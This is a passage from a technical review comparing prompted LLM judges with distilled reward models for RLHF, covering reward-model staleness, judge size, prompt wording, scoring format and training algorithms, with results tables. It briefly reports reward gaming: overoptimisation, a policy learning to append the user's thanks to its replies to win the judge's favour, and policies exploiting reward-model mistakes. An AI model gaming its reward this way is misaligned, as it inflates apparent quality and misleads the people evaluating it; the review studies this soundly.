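Better evidence comes from retraining the reward model and seeing whether the policy improves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled them in place of human raters. A much smaller reward model then learned from the labels and was used for the next round of reinforcement learning. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed over the rounds, as one would expect if an outdated reward model was part of the problem. Training on all the pairs collected so far worked much better than the alternatives.

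However, most of the gains ran out after three rounds, and some of the gap remained after four, whichever design the researchers chose. Their reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so limited capacity may explain some of the remaining gap. Even after training on plenty of fresh text, a small model can be unable to represent the preferences of a model a hundred times its size, so refreshing it would not make it equivalent to the larger model. A prompted judge is limited only by its own accuracy.

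Ackermann and colleagues tested a remedy for reward model staleness that needs no new labels, called off-policy corrected reward modeling. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model on the original stored pairs, weighting each pair based on how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, relative to the SFT baseline. They compared this method with standard proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, trained against a fixed reward model.

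Their other baseline collects fresh text without asking anyone to judge it. The current policy writes ten replies to each prompt, and a separate model groups the replies that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, a reply from it is labeled preferred and a reply from another group is labeled rejected. The reward model then trains on these labels too. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version because they found no public code.

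The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference responses. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model made these comparisons and also labelled the training data.

| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Retrained on invented labels | Corrected on stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
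| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The policies trained on invented labels did worse than those with a fixed reward model in three of the four cases, even though their reward models had seen text from the current policy. Fresh text is therefore not enough without good labels. A weak prompted judge could likewise do as badly as a stale reward model, even when it is applied to fresh responses.

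The correction improved every policy, by nine to eleven points on summaries and about three on chat, and added only 19% to the running time in one setup. But the improvement is weaker evidence for staleness than it seems.

One reason is that Ackermann and colleagues also changed the drift penalty. Standard PPO penalises distance from the SFT baseline throughout. Their method resets the reference point each time it retrains the reward model, so the policy only has to stay close to where it was at that point. In a separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B, standard PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference but the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the gain came without retraining the reward model. Weakening the penalty also helped PPO, though not as much as the full method.

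Xu and colleagues found something similar with DPO. When they moved the reference point along with the policy, online DPO's win rate on summaries rose from 77.2% to 89.5%, more than twice the gain from switching to fresh data. Some problems that seem to come from a stale reward model may therefore come from keeping the policy too close to its starting point. Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both kept the reference point fixed.

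The other reason is that the correction in Ackermann and colleagues' language model experiments was very mild. Raw weights vary so much that training on them is unstable, so the researchers flatten them. The weight they use is

w = [p / (0.9 · p₀ + 0.1 · p)]^0.001

where p is the current policy's probability of writing the stored pair and p₀ is the SFT baseline's. The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is e^100 times less likely to write still keeps about 90% of its weight. The retrained reward model therefore learns from nearly the same data as the original one, in nearly the same proportions.

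A larger exponent corrects for drift more strongly, and the researchers tried values up to 0.03 without the 0.9 mixture. As the exponent rose, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. If the correction caused the gain, one would expect some trend. The experiments lack an obvious control, retraining the reward model on the stored pairs with equal weights. That would show whether the gain comes from correcting for drift or from giving the policy a new reward model whose mistakes it hasn't yet learned to exploit.

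In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), PPO also trained faster and produced a policy that did better on a held-out test when the reward model was adapted to the policy's latest responses. Overall, there is reasonably good evidence that staleness is a real effect. Its size is much less certain, and in these experiments it seems too small to explain a 70–30 split by itself.

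### A refreshed reward model against direct labels

A study from Google DeepMind suggests that a refreshed reward model can do better than getting labels directly, at least when labels are scarce. If staleness were a reward model's only weakness, the two should do about equally well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with several schedules for updating the reward model. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human rater.

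In the offline version, the SFT baseline writes all the responses, the reward model learns from the labels once, and the policy then trains against it. In the online version, the reward model and the policy both update after every 64 prompts. When it also used a method for choosing which pairs to label, the online version matched the offline version's 200,000-label result with fewer than 20,000 labels.

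Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the fresh labels, without a reward model, as OAIF does. This worked somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online version that kept a reward model. Guo and colleagues' policy did much better with direct verdicts than with a reward model, but their reward model was frozen, while Asghari and colleagues' learned from every new label.

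The online version also gets more training pairs from each label. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes sixteen responses, and the simulated rater compares two of them. The reward model learns from those 64 comparisons and then ranks all the responses, including sixteen to each of 64 new prompts that the rater never sees. The policy trains on about 256 pairs, only 64 of which the rater compared.

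That is a clear advantage with human raters. It is less clear with a prompted judge, which could compare all 256 pairs if the developer paid for the extra calls. The performance of the reward-model-free version also depended on its tuning, and the researchers report the best result they could get from it rather than a matched comparison.

Continuously updating the reward model didn't remove every problem. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods collapsed after enough training, and fixed this by adding a small positive number to each reinforcement signal. The reward model was learning from current responses throughout, so an outdated reward model can't easily explain the collapse. Unstable policy training is a separate risk that would presumably apply to a prompted judge too.

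None of these studies trains one policy with a refreshed distilled model and another with the prompted judge that labels the distilled model's data. In Asghari and colleagues' work, the labeller is a trained reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model using the policy's own responses and compares it with a reward model that never changes and one that keeps training on stored preferences. The second baseline helps separate the effect of fresh text from the effect of extra training. But the prompted model in the study, GPT-4.1-mini, only evaluates the finished policies.

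Ackermann and colleagues could have made the missing comparison with one more training run. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the stored summary pairs and also judged the final policies. The policy won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries when trained with a fixed reward model, and 70.4% when trained with the corrected one. The researchers already had the prompt, the judge and the training code, so they could also have had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policy's own summaries during training. A win rate well above 70.4% would have been evidence that a prompted judge offers a benefit that refreshing the reward model does not.

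## Judge size, prompt wording and scoring format

The extra run Ackermann and colleagues could have made would still have tested only one judge, with one prompt and one scoring format. Judge size and prompt wording have each changed win rates at least as much as the choice between prompting a judge and distilling it. The scoring format strongly affects how often a judge agrees with people.

### Judge size

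Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2, Extra-Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L), label the same sample of summary pairs with the same prompt. Separately, Guo and colleagues used online DPO to train an XS policy on Reddit TL;DR, once with each of these judges. The table shows both sets of results, with win rates based on Gemini Pro's judgments.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Same position chosen in both orders | OAIF win rate vs SFT baseline | vs RLAIF | vs offline DPO | vs RLHF |
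|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 87% | 52% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 82% | 41% | 36% | 50% |

Every row uses the same RLAIF policy, whose reward model learned from PaLM 2 L's labels. The policy trained with a prompted judge easily beats the RLAIF policy, roughly ties with it or loses to it, depending only on the judge's size.

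The 41% is compatible with the finding that a policy trained directly by an XS judge beat a distilled one 60% of the time, because the two policies faced different opponents. Lee and colleagues' reward model had learned from the same XS judge, while Guo and colleagues' had learned from a judge that agrees with people 15 points more often. Prompting the judge during training can help when the judges are equally good, but may not make up for a much weaker judge.

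The source of the reward model's labels probably doesn't fully explain the drop from a 60% win rate to 41%. When Lee and colleagues switched that source from XS to L, the policy's win rate against the baseline rose only from 68% to 71%. The XS judge's bias towards the second summary probably also did more harm in OAIF, which relies on pairwise verdicts and ignores the judge's confidence in them. Scoring one summary at a time, as in direct RLAIF, avoids this problem.

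A smaller judge could also reverse the result that best supports prompting a judge during training. Online DPO with the L judge won at least 70% of the time against online DPO with a fixed reward model, but Guo and colleagues didn't run that comparison with the other judges. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how they would have done. The policy trained with the fixed reward model beat RLAIF between 50% and 67% of the time, and the S judge's policy beat RLAIF 52% of the time. The S judge's policy would therefore beat the reward-model policy between 35% and 52% of the time, and the XS judge's policy would beat it between 26% and 41% of the time. If this is right, a developer who can only run a small judge at every step would do at least as well by having a large judge label stored pairs once.

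Labeler agreement is a poor guide to these results. Agreement rises by 11 points from XS to S and by only 4 from S to L, but the policies improve much more in the second step. Against RLAIF, the log-odds gain is 0.45 from XS to S and 1.44 from S to L, and the pattern is similar against the other three opponents. Stored pairs often come from two different models, so one summary may be clearly better. In OAIF, both summaries come from the same policy and may be close in quality, so perhaps only the largest judge can reliably tell them apart. The evaluation may also exaggerate the L judge's advantage because Gemini Pro used the same written criteria as the training judge.

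Human ratings show a similar but less extreme pattern. On a five-point scale, raters gave the XS judge's policy 3.41, RLHF 3.38, offline DPO 3.46, and the L judge's policy 3.95. They rated the XS judge's policy and offline DPO almost the same, even though Gemini Pro preferred offline DPO 64% of the time.

A small judge can be good enough for some tasks. Guo and colleagues also trained a larger policy, PaLM 2 S, on helpful dialogue with an XS judge. In evaluations by Gemini Pro, this policy beat the SFT baseline 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With an L judge, the figures were 92% and 89%. Training with the XS judge therefore beat offline DPO on dialogue but lost to it on summaries, though the policies in the two experiments were different sizes.

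Position bias may explain much of the XS judge's low agreement, and Lee and colleagues mention it as a possible factor. If a judge is no better than a coin flip on pairs where it picks the same position in both orders, XS would have to be right on 79% of its other pairs to reach 62.7% overall. The figure is 80% for S and 84% for L, so the three judges would be much closer on those pairs than they are overall. This estimate is rough, because those pairs are probably easier and because averaging the two orders may recover some information from the rest. But it suggests that a small judge could do better with a format in which position can't matter.

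### Stronger judges and weak fine-tuning data

A stronger judge may also help for reasons unrelated to whether a developer prompts or distills it. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that much of the gain from AI feedback comes from making up for weak fine-tuning data. Developers of open models often use GPT-3.5 to write the responses for supervised fine-tuning and GPT-4 to judge responses in preference training. The policy can then improve just by catching up with the stronger model.

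To test this, they took about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with GPT-3.5, and trained models from several open families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the usual pipeline, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the requests, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between responses to the other 90%. In the alternative, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's responses to all the requests, with no preference training. They scored the models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model.

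When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most of them. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone matched or beat this two-step process for every model. When GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning data and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude as teacher and judge.

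The evaluation was biased, but it's hard to say in which direction. The same model gave the feedback and scored the results, using the same prompt, which should have helped the policies trained on that feedback. But the policies that copied GPT-4's responses may have benefited too, if GPT-4 rates its own style more highly. The study had no human raters, who could have settled this.

The same is true of Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments. Their SFT baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. They could instead have had PaLM 2 L write summaries of the same posts and fine-tuned the XS policy on those. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues tried this kind of baseline, so some of the gains in both papers could come from the weakness of the baseline they used. But AI feedback doesn't always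 need a stronger judge to work. In the direct RLAIF run on dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and raters still preferred the trained policy.

This doesn't favour either method, since Sharma and colleagues never prompted a judge during training, but it affects how to read a win rate over the SFT baseline. If both methods mostly make up for weak fine-tuning data, they would add less to a stronger baseline, and the gap between them might shrink too.

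They also tried a distilled reward model with PPO. The reward model matched GPT-4's preference on 84% of held-out pairs, but the best PPO policy gained only 3.4 points over the SFT baseline, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They blame their limited computing budget, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that each training pair contained one response from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model. A reward model can get many of those pairs right by learning to recognise GPT-3.5's style, which doesn't help much when it compares responses from the same policy.

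### Prompt wording

Lee and colleagues tested eleven prompts for judging summaries with the same model, PaLM 2 L. Agreement with humans ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%, a wider gap than the one between PaLM 2 L and S. The best prompt gave detailed definitions and asked for written reasoning, while the worst gave the same definitions with eight worked examples. Agreement fell from 78.0% to 72.8% when they sampled sixteen pieces of reasoning at a high temperature, for variety, and averaged the verdicts.

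The best prompt depended on the task. For helpful dialogue it was a short instruction with written reasoning (69.1%), and for harmless dialogue it was a short instruction with two examples (72.1%). Lee and colleagues were surprised that examples helped only on the harmlessness task. The prompt's wording may explain this. The judge is told to pick the more harmful response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so a judge could reasonably pick the better response unless an example showed which answer to give.

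Agreement also depends on which pairs researchers use to measure it. With the same judge and the detailed prompt without reasoning, Lee and colleagues measured 77.4% on summaries and Guo and colleagues measured 73.2%, most likely because Lee and colleagues used only pairs on which the human rater was confident. This four-point difference is as large as the difference between the L and S judges, so agreement figures from different papers aren't comparable.

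Lee and colleagues tested whether better agreement leads to better policies by training two distilled RLAIF policies on summaries. The only difference was the prompt that PaLM 2 L used to label the stored pairs. The short prompt asked which summary was better, while the detailed one defined the criteria and asked for reasoning first.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
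| Judge's agreement with humans | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's agreement with humans | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate vs SFT baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Policy's win rate vs the other policy | 41% | 59% |
| The same, adjusted for response length | 45% | 55% |

People preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt, even though its reward model was almost four points less accurate. A developer who chose between the two reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs would have gotten the worse policy.

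The policy trained on the XS judge's labels further weakens the case that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. Its reward model agreed with humans on only 66.4% of pairs, but the policy beat the baseline 68% of the time. The short-prompt policy beat the baseline 63% of the time, although its reward model was more than 11 points more accurate. These ratings come from different sessions, and results for the same recipe varied by four points between them, but adding four points to the short-prompt policy's win rate would still not put it ahead of the XS policy.

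One possible explanation is that the detailed prompt produced more extreme labels than the short one, since a judge that has just written "Summary 1 is better" will probably put almost all its probability on "1". A reward model trained on more extreme labels would push the policy further from the SFT baseline under the same penalty, without being any more accurate. Lee and colleagues don't report the confidence of either set of labels, so this is a guess. They trained one policy with each prompt, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the result.

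Accuracy on held-out pairs is still useful for detecting a bad reward model, and it ranked the reward models trained on XS, L and human labels in the same order as their policies. But a gap of a few points between two reward models doesn't show which will train the better policy. This makes it hard to use the difference in accuracy between the judge and the reward model to measure what is lost in distillation.

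Changing the prompt had about as large an effect as changing the method. The policy trained with the detailed prompt won 59% of comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. The direct RLAIF policy beat the distilled one 60% of the time, or 56% after the same adjustment, but the judge's prompt also differed between those two policies.

A prompted judge also lets developers change the reward without collecting new labels. Guo and colleagues trained three policies on helpful dialogue with prompts that asked the judge to prefer helpful responses, helpful and short ones, or helpful and very short ones. The average responses were about 120, 90 and 40 tokens long, respectively, and human quality scores were 4.08, 3.72 and 3.26 out of 5. The offline DPO policy scored 3.44 on the same task, below the first two policies but above the third. The prompts told the judge to trade some helpfulness for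 brevity, so the lower scores aren't really a failure of the judge, but they show how much a policy's score can depend on a few sentences in the judge's prompt.

The same flexibility can give the prompted judge an advantage in experiments. In early runs, the policy learned to write the user's thanks after its own reply, presumably because the judge scored such replies higher. Guo and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to treat them as unhelpful. With a distilled reward model, they would have had to relabel the stored pairs and retrain the model, and stored pairs from other models might contain few such replies. This is a real benefit of prompting, but it also means that researchers can keep improving the prompted judge during development while the reward model stays the same.

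### Scoring format

A judge can score each response alone (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats with ten judges on about 1,000 pairs each from Reddit TL;DR, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. In the pointwise format, the judge was asked to score each response from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher score counted as preferred. The pointwise and pairwise prompts for summaries used the same definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, so this is a much cleaner test of format than the direct RLAIF experiment.

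The table shows the results on summaries. The last two columns split the pairwise results by the position of the summary that humans preferred, and are missing for two judges.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, better summary first | Pairwise, better summary second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 72.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.9% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 78.5% |
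| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 71.4% | 58.4% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 67.4% | 58.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 68.5% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 58.1% | 27.5% | 93.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 64.6% | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 65.7% | 71.5% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | 61.0% | 57.1% | 66.8% |

Pointwise scoring agreed with humans more often than pairwise scoring for every judge, by 5.8 points on average, and it also did better in all 18 dialogue results. Position bias in the pairwise judgments may explain the gap (see the last two columns). Llama 3 70B agreed with humans 94% of the time when the better summary came second and only 28% when it came first, so it was mostly choosing the second summary. (The paper calls this model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.) The same judge gained the most from pointwise scoring, almost 16 points.

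These results also contradict the idea that position bias goes away as judges get larger. In all four families with two sizes, the gap between the two positions was bigger for the larger model. For Qwen2, it was 27 points for the 72-billion-parameter model and 9 for the 7-billion one. A 27-point gap means Qwen2 72B chose the same position in both orders on at least 27% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. PaLM 2 XS, S and L may have followed a different pattern from other families.

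Size also doesn't reliably predict how good a judge is. Gemma 2 9B did as well as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B when scoring summaries one at a time. All ten judges date from 2024 or earlier, so today's small judges may be considerably better, and the sizes at which a prompted judge overtakes a distilled reward model will have changed too.

The true advantage of pointwise scoring may be smaller than the table suggests, because He and colleagues calculated pairwise agreement separately for each order and averaged the two figures. When a judge picks the same position in both orders, it's right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half right. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner, which may recover some information from those pairs. Using that method here would have been a fairer test.

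The other reason is that the judges gave whole-number scores, so two summaries will often tie, and the paper's description doesn't explain how such pairs count. If they were left out, the pointwise figure would cover only the pairs that the judge could separate. Counting each tie as half right would then erase the advantage of Llama 3.1 405B if about 22% of its pairs were tied. He and colleagues found that Qwen2 72B's scores on tied pairs correlate well with GPT-4's (0.83), but this shows only that the judge can tell a good pair from a bad one, and training the policy requires knowing which of two similar responses is better. Taking the weighted average of the score probabilities, as in direct RLAIF, would break most of the ties.

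The dialogue results need more caution. On harmless dialogue, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 79% of pairs when it scored responses, but on only 56% when it chose between them. Some of that gap may come from confusion about the question, because the pairwise prompt again asked for the more harmful response but ended with "Preferred Response=". The scoring prompt clearly said that 10 meant extremely harmful.

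If pointwise scoring is better, the choice of format biased the two main head-to-head experiments in opposite directions. In the direct RLAIF experiment, only the direct policy learned from pointwise scores, so the format would have favoured it. The XS judge was about as biased towards the second position as Llama 3 70B, and judges with that bias seem to gain the most from pointwise scoring. This makes it more likely that the format explains much of the direct policy's lead. In OAIF, the prompted judge compared responses in pairs at every step, so Guo and colleagues may have understated what a prompted judge can do, especially a small one.

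### The same judge with different training algorithms

There is mixed evidence that better agreement with humans leads to better policies. He and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B policies with Qwen2 72B as the judge in every run, either scoring responses or choosing between them. The table gives win rates against the SFT baseline, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Judge's format | Summaries | Average summary length (characters) | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
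|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Pairwise | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | Pointwise | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Pointwise | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four responses | Pointwise | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| Direct advantage regression | Pointwise | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 85.8% |

RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the policy's other responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. Direct advantage regression (DAR), the paper's own method, fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to those the judge scored highly.

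With the same judge and scores, changing the algorithm shifted the win rate on summaries by 32 points, far more than the difference between prompted and distilled rewards in most of the experiments so far. The effect was also large enough to cancel the benefit of having a judge during training. An offline DPO policy trained on stored human preferences beat the baseline 67.2% of the time on summaries and 81.3% on helpful dialogue, compared with 65.9% and 72.9% for the PPO policy, which had a judge scoring every response.

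Tuning accounts for some of this. He and colleagues tuned PPO only on helpful dialogue, found it very sensitive to its settings, and cite other researchers who got it to work better. On summaries, PPO's win rate varied by about five points between runs, compared with less than two for every other method.

The two policies that reached 98% also differ from RLOO in how far they could move from the baseline. For each response, DAR calculates a weight

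w = (SFT baseline's probability / current policy's probability)^0.1 × exp(A / 0.05)

where A is how much better the response scored than the average of four responses to the same prompt, rescaled so that a typical difference is about 1. It then caps the weight at 20. Because dividing by 0.05 multiplies A by 20, a response only 0.15 above average already reaches the cap if the policy hasn't moved far from the baseline. One that is 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. So DAR mostly amounts to copying the policy's above-average responses and ignoring the rest, which would explain why fine-tuning on the best of four did equally well on summaries.

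The exponent of 0.1 also makes the penalty for drift weak. When He and colleagues strengthened it on helpful dialogue, the responses got shorter and the win rate fell. The DAR policy's summaries were about 50% longer than the RLOO policy's, and the best-of-four policy's were two and a half times as long. GPT-4 Turbo may have preferred the longer summaries, and the results aren't adjusted for length. As with the moving reference point in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, some of the apparent gain from using the reward better may come from a looser penalty.

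The effect of format is hard to see in these figures because the algorithm changed along with it. Qwen2 72B agreed with humans on 75.0% of summary pairs when scoring and 71.4% when choosing, but RLOO with scores did only two points better than online DPO with pairwise choices, and slightly worse on helpful dialogue. Scores did make training faster, as the methods that used them needed a third to a fifth as many judgements as the pairwise ones. Running online DPO with the same pairs and picking the winner by comparing the two scores would have separated the two effects.

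The choice of algorithm doesn't always matter this much. He and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2 7B using a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, DAR reached 8.53 and RLOO 8.50, each with a margin of about 0.07. Before this training, the model scored 8.40. It was already good at the task, so neither algorithm had much room to improve it.

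## Generative judges against scalar reward models, 2025 and 2026

A prompted judge differs from a distilled reward model in two ways. It has not been trained to judge, and it answers in text instead of a number. Recent studies add a generative judge that is trained on preferences but still answers in text, which lets researchers measure the two differences separately. Comparing a prompted judge with a trained one measures the effect of training, and comparing a trained judge with a scalar reward model measures the effect of answering in text. Papers often call both kinds of judge "generative reward models", so it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

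*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared off-the-shelf judges with trained ones. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compared trained judges with scalar reward models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared an off-the-shelf judge with scalar reward models that other groups had released, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added trained judges to that comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained judges with each other.

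| Study | Rewards used to train policies | Same labels? | Same size? | Who or what evaluated the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Off-the-shelf judge, scalar reward models | No | No (72B against 27B and 8B) | Language models and rule checks |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, plus trained judges | No | No (trained judges 4B and 8B) | Language models |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Trained judge, scalar reward model | Yes, but the judge also saw written reasons | Yes (3B or 8B) | Language models and answer keys |
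| Xu, Zuo and colleagues | Trained judge, scalar reward model | Yes | Apparently | Capability benchmarks |
| Raychev and colleagues | Off-the-shelf and trained judges | The off-the-shelf judge has none | Yes (4B) | The 32B model that wrote the labels |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Two trained judges | Yes, but one also learned from written critiques | Yes (7B) | Four language models |

None of the main results relies on human ratings of the policies. The scalar reward models learned from human preferences or other existing data, not from the verdicts of the judge they competed with, so these comparisons don't measure how much a developer would lose by distilling that judge.

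### Off-the-shelf judges against released reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already good at following instructions. They had it write two responses to each of about 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. Each reward source scored both responses, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest difference and trained the model on them with DPO. All the responses came from the starting model and stayed fixed during training, so the judge and the reward models scored the same text and none had the advantage of scoring fresh responses.

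The off-the-shelf judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled scores per response. They also prompted the same model in two other ways. In one, borrowed from the UltraFeedback dataset, the model gave separate scores from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness. In the other, which was their own method, the model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each request and scored the response on every item. Small programs checked items such as a required keyword, and the final score was a weighted average.

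The scalar reward models were Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, with 8 billion. The table shows the scores of the resulting policies, with the trained judges from Chen and colleagues in the last three rows. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates against a fixed reference model, as evaluated by a language model. IFEval measures how often responses follow instructions that a program can check, and InFoBench measures the share of a request's requirements that a response meets.

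| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge, one overall score | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge, four qualities | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Judge, checklists | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork, 27B scalar | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
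| ArmoRM, 8B scalar | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| RubricRM, 8B trained judge | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | – | – |
| RightDiff, 4B trained judge | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 | – | – |
| RightDiff, 8B trained judge | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 | – | – |

Training with a single overall score from the 72B judge left the policy worse than it started on all five measures. A scalar reward model a ninth of the judge's size did better on four of them. So a large judge doesn't always have the clear advantage it had in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

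Coarse scores are the likely cause. One request asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge averaged 100 out of 100 for both the correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. Averaging 25 samples doesn't help when every sample is at the maximum. On the checklist items, the same model averaged 95 for the correct answer and 0 for the garbled one. Skywork's scores also separated the two responses, but it gave very different scores (33 and 8) to two good sentences containing the word "dense".

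Replacing the overall score with checklists raised the policy's results by 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, 3.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 8.0 on InFoBench. Skywork's lead over the plain judge on the same tests was 4.1, 8.1 and 5.9 points. How the researchers questioned the judge therefore mattered about as much as whether they used a judge or a reward model, as in Lee and colleagues' prompt experiments. The checking programs also helped on FollowBench, another test of detailed instructions, where the policy met all the constraints 71.4% of the time before training, 73.8% after training without the programs and 75.3% after training with them.

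The checklist paper's title overstates these results. Checklists were the best source on both instruction tests in the table, which measure the item-by-item compliance that a checklist trains. On the two tests that cover more general requests, Skywork was ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tried a baseline of the kind Sharma and colleagues recommended, fine-tuning the policy directly on the 72B model's responses. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 51.3% to 32.6%. Sharma and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a strong model's responses could match AI feedback, but their policies started from much weaker fine-tuning data. When the policy is already good, the gains from feedback are harder to explain as making up for weak fine-tuning data.

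Scoring the responses with checklists took the 72B judge 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while the DPO run took about three hours. Using five samples per score cut the judging time to 40 hours but gave less consistent results on the hardest instructions. Because the pairs were fixed, the researchers had to score them only once.

### Adding trained judges to the same comparison

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to compare responses in four steps. The judge lists the differences between the two responses and marks which ones matter, turns those into a rubric, applies each rule to both responses, and then picks a winner. A much larger model wrote 50,000 demonstrations of this process, based on pairs with existing preference labels. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the judge on 5,000 pairs that it got right only some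 of the time.

The finished judges then labeled pairs for DPO, with the same policy and settings as Viswanathan and colleagues used. The 8B judge produced the best policy on all three measures. Its lead over Skywork was 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, 2.3 on AlpacaEval and 1.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the two are roughly tied.

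The two studies aren't independent evidence either. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4, the starting policy, Skywork, ArmoRM and the three ways of using a judge match the earlier study's to the decimal in all 21 cells. New training runs wouldn't produce identical results, so these rows almost certainly come from the earlier paper, and only the last three rows of the table are new. Chen and colleagues also describe the off-the-shelf judge as GPT-4o, but the earlier study used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the results aren't evidence about GPT-4o.

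The new rows suggest that training can make up for size. An 8B judge trained on preferences beat the 72B off-the-shelf judge on length-controlled AlpacaEval, by 9 points when the 72B judge gave one overall score and by about 4 when it scored four qualities. Part of the lead may come from the format, because the trained judges compared two responses while the 72B judge scored them one at a time.

Chen and colleagues also argue that their judge resists favoring long responses. The AlpacaEval figures don't support this. Length control lowers the win rate of the 8B judge's policy by 4.6 points and that of Skywork's policy by 3.3. If anything, length contributed slightly more to the RightDiff policy's raw win rate.

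### The same labels and the same backbone

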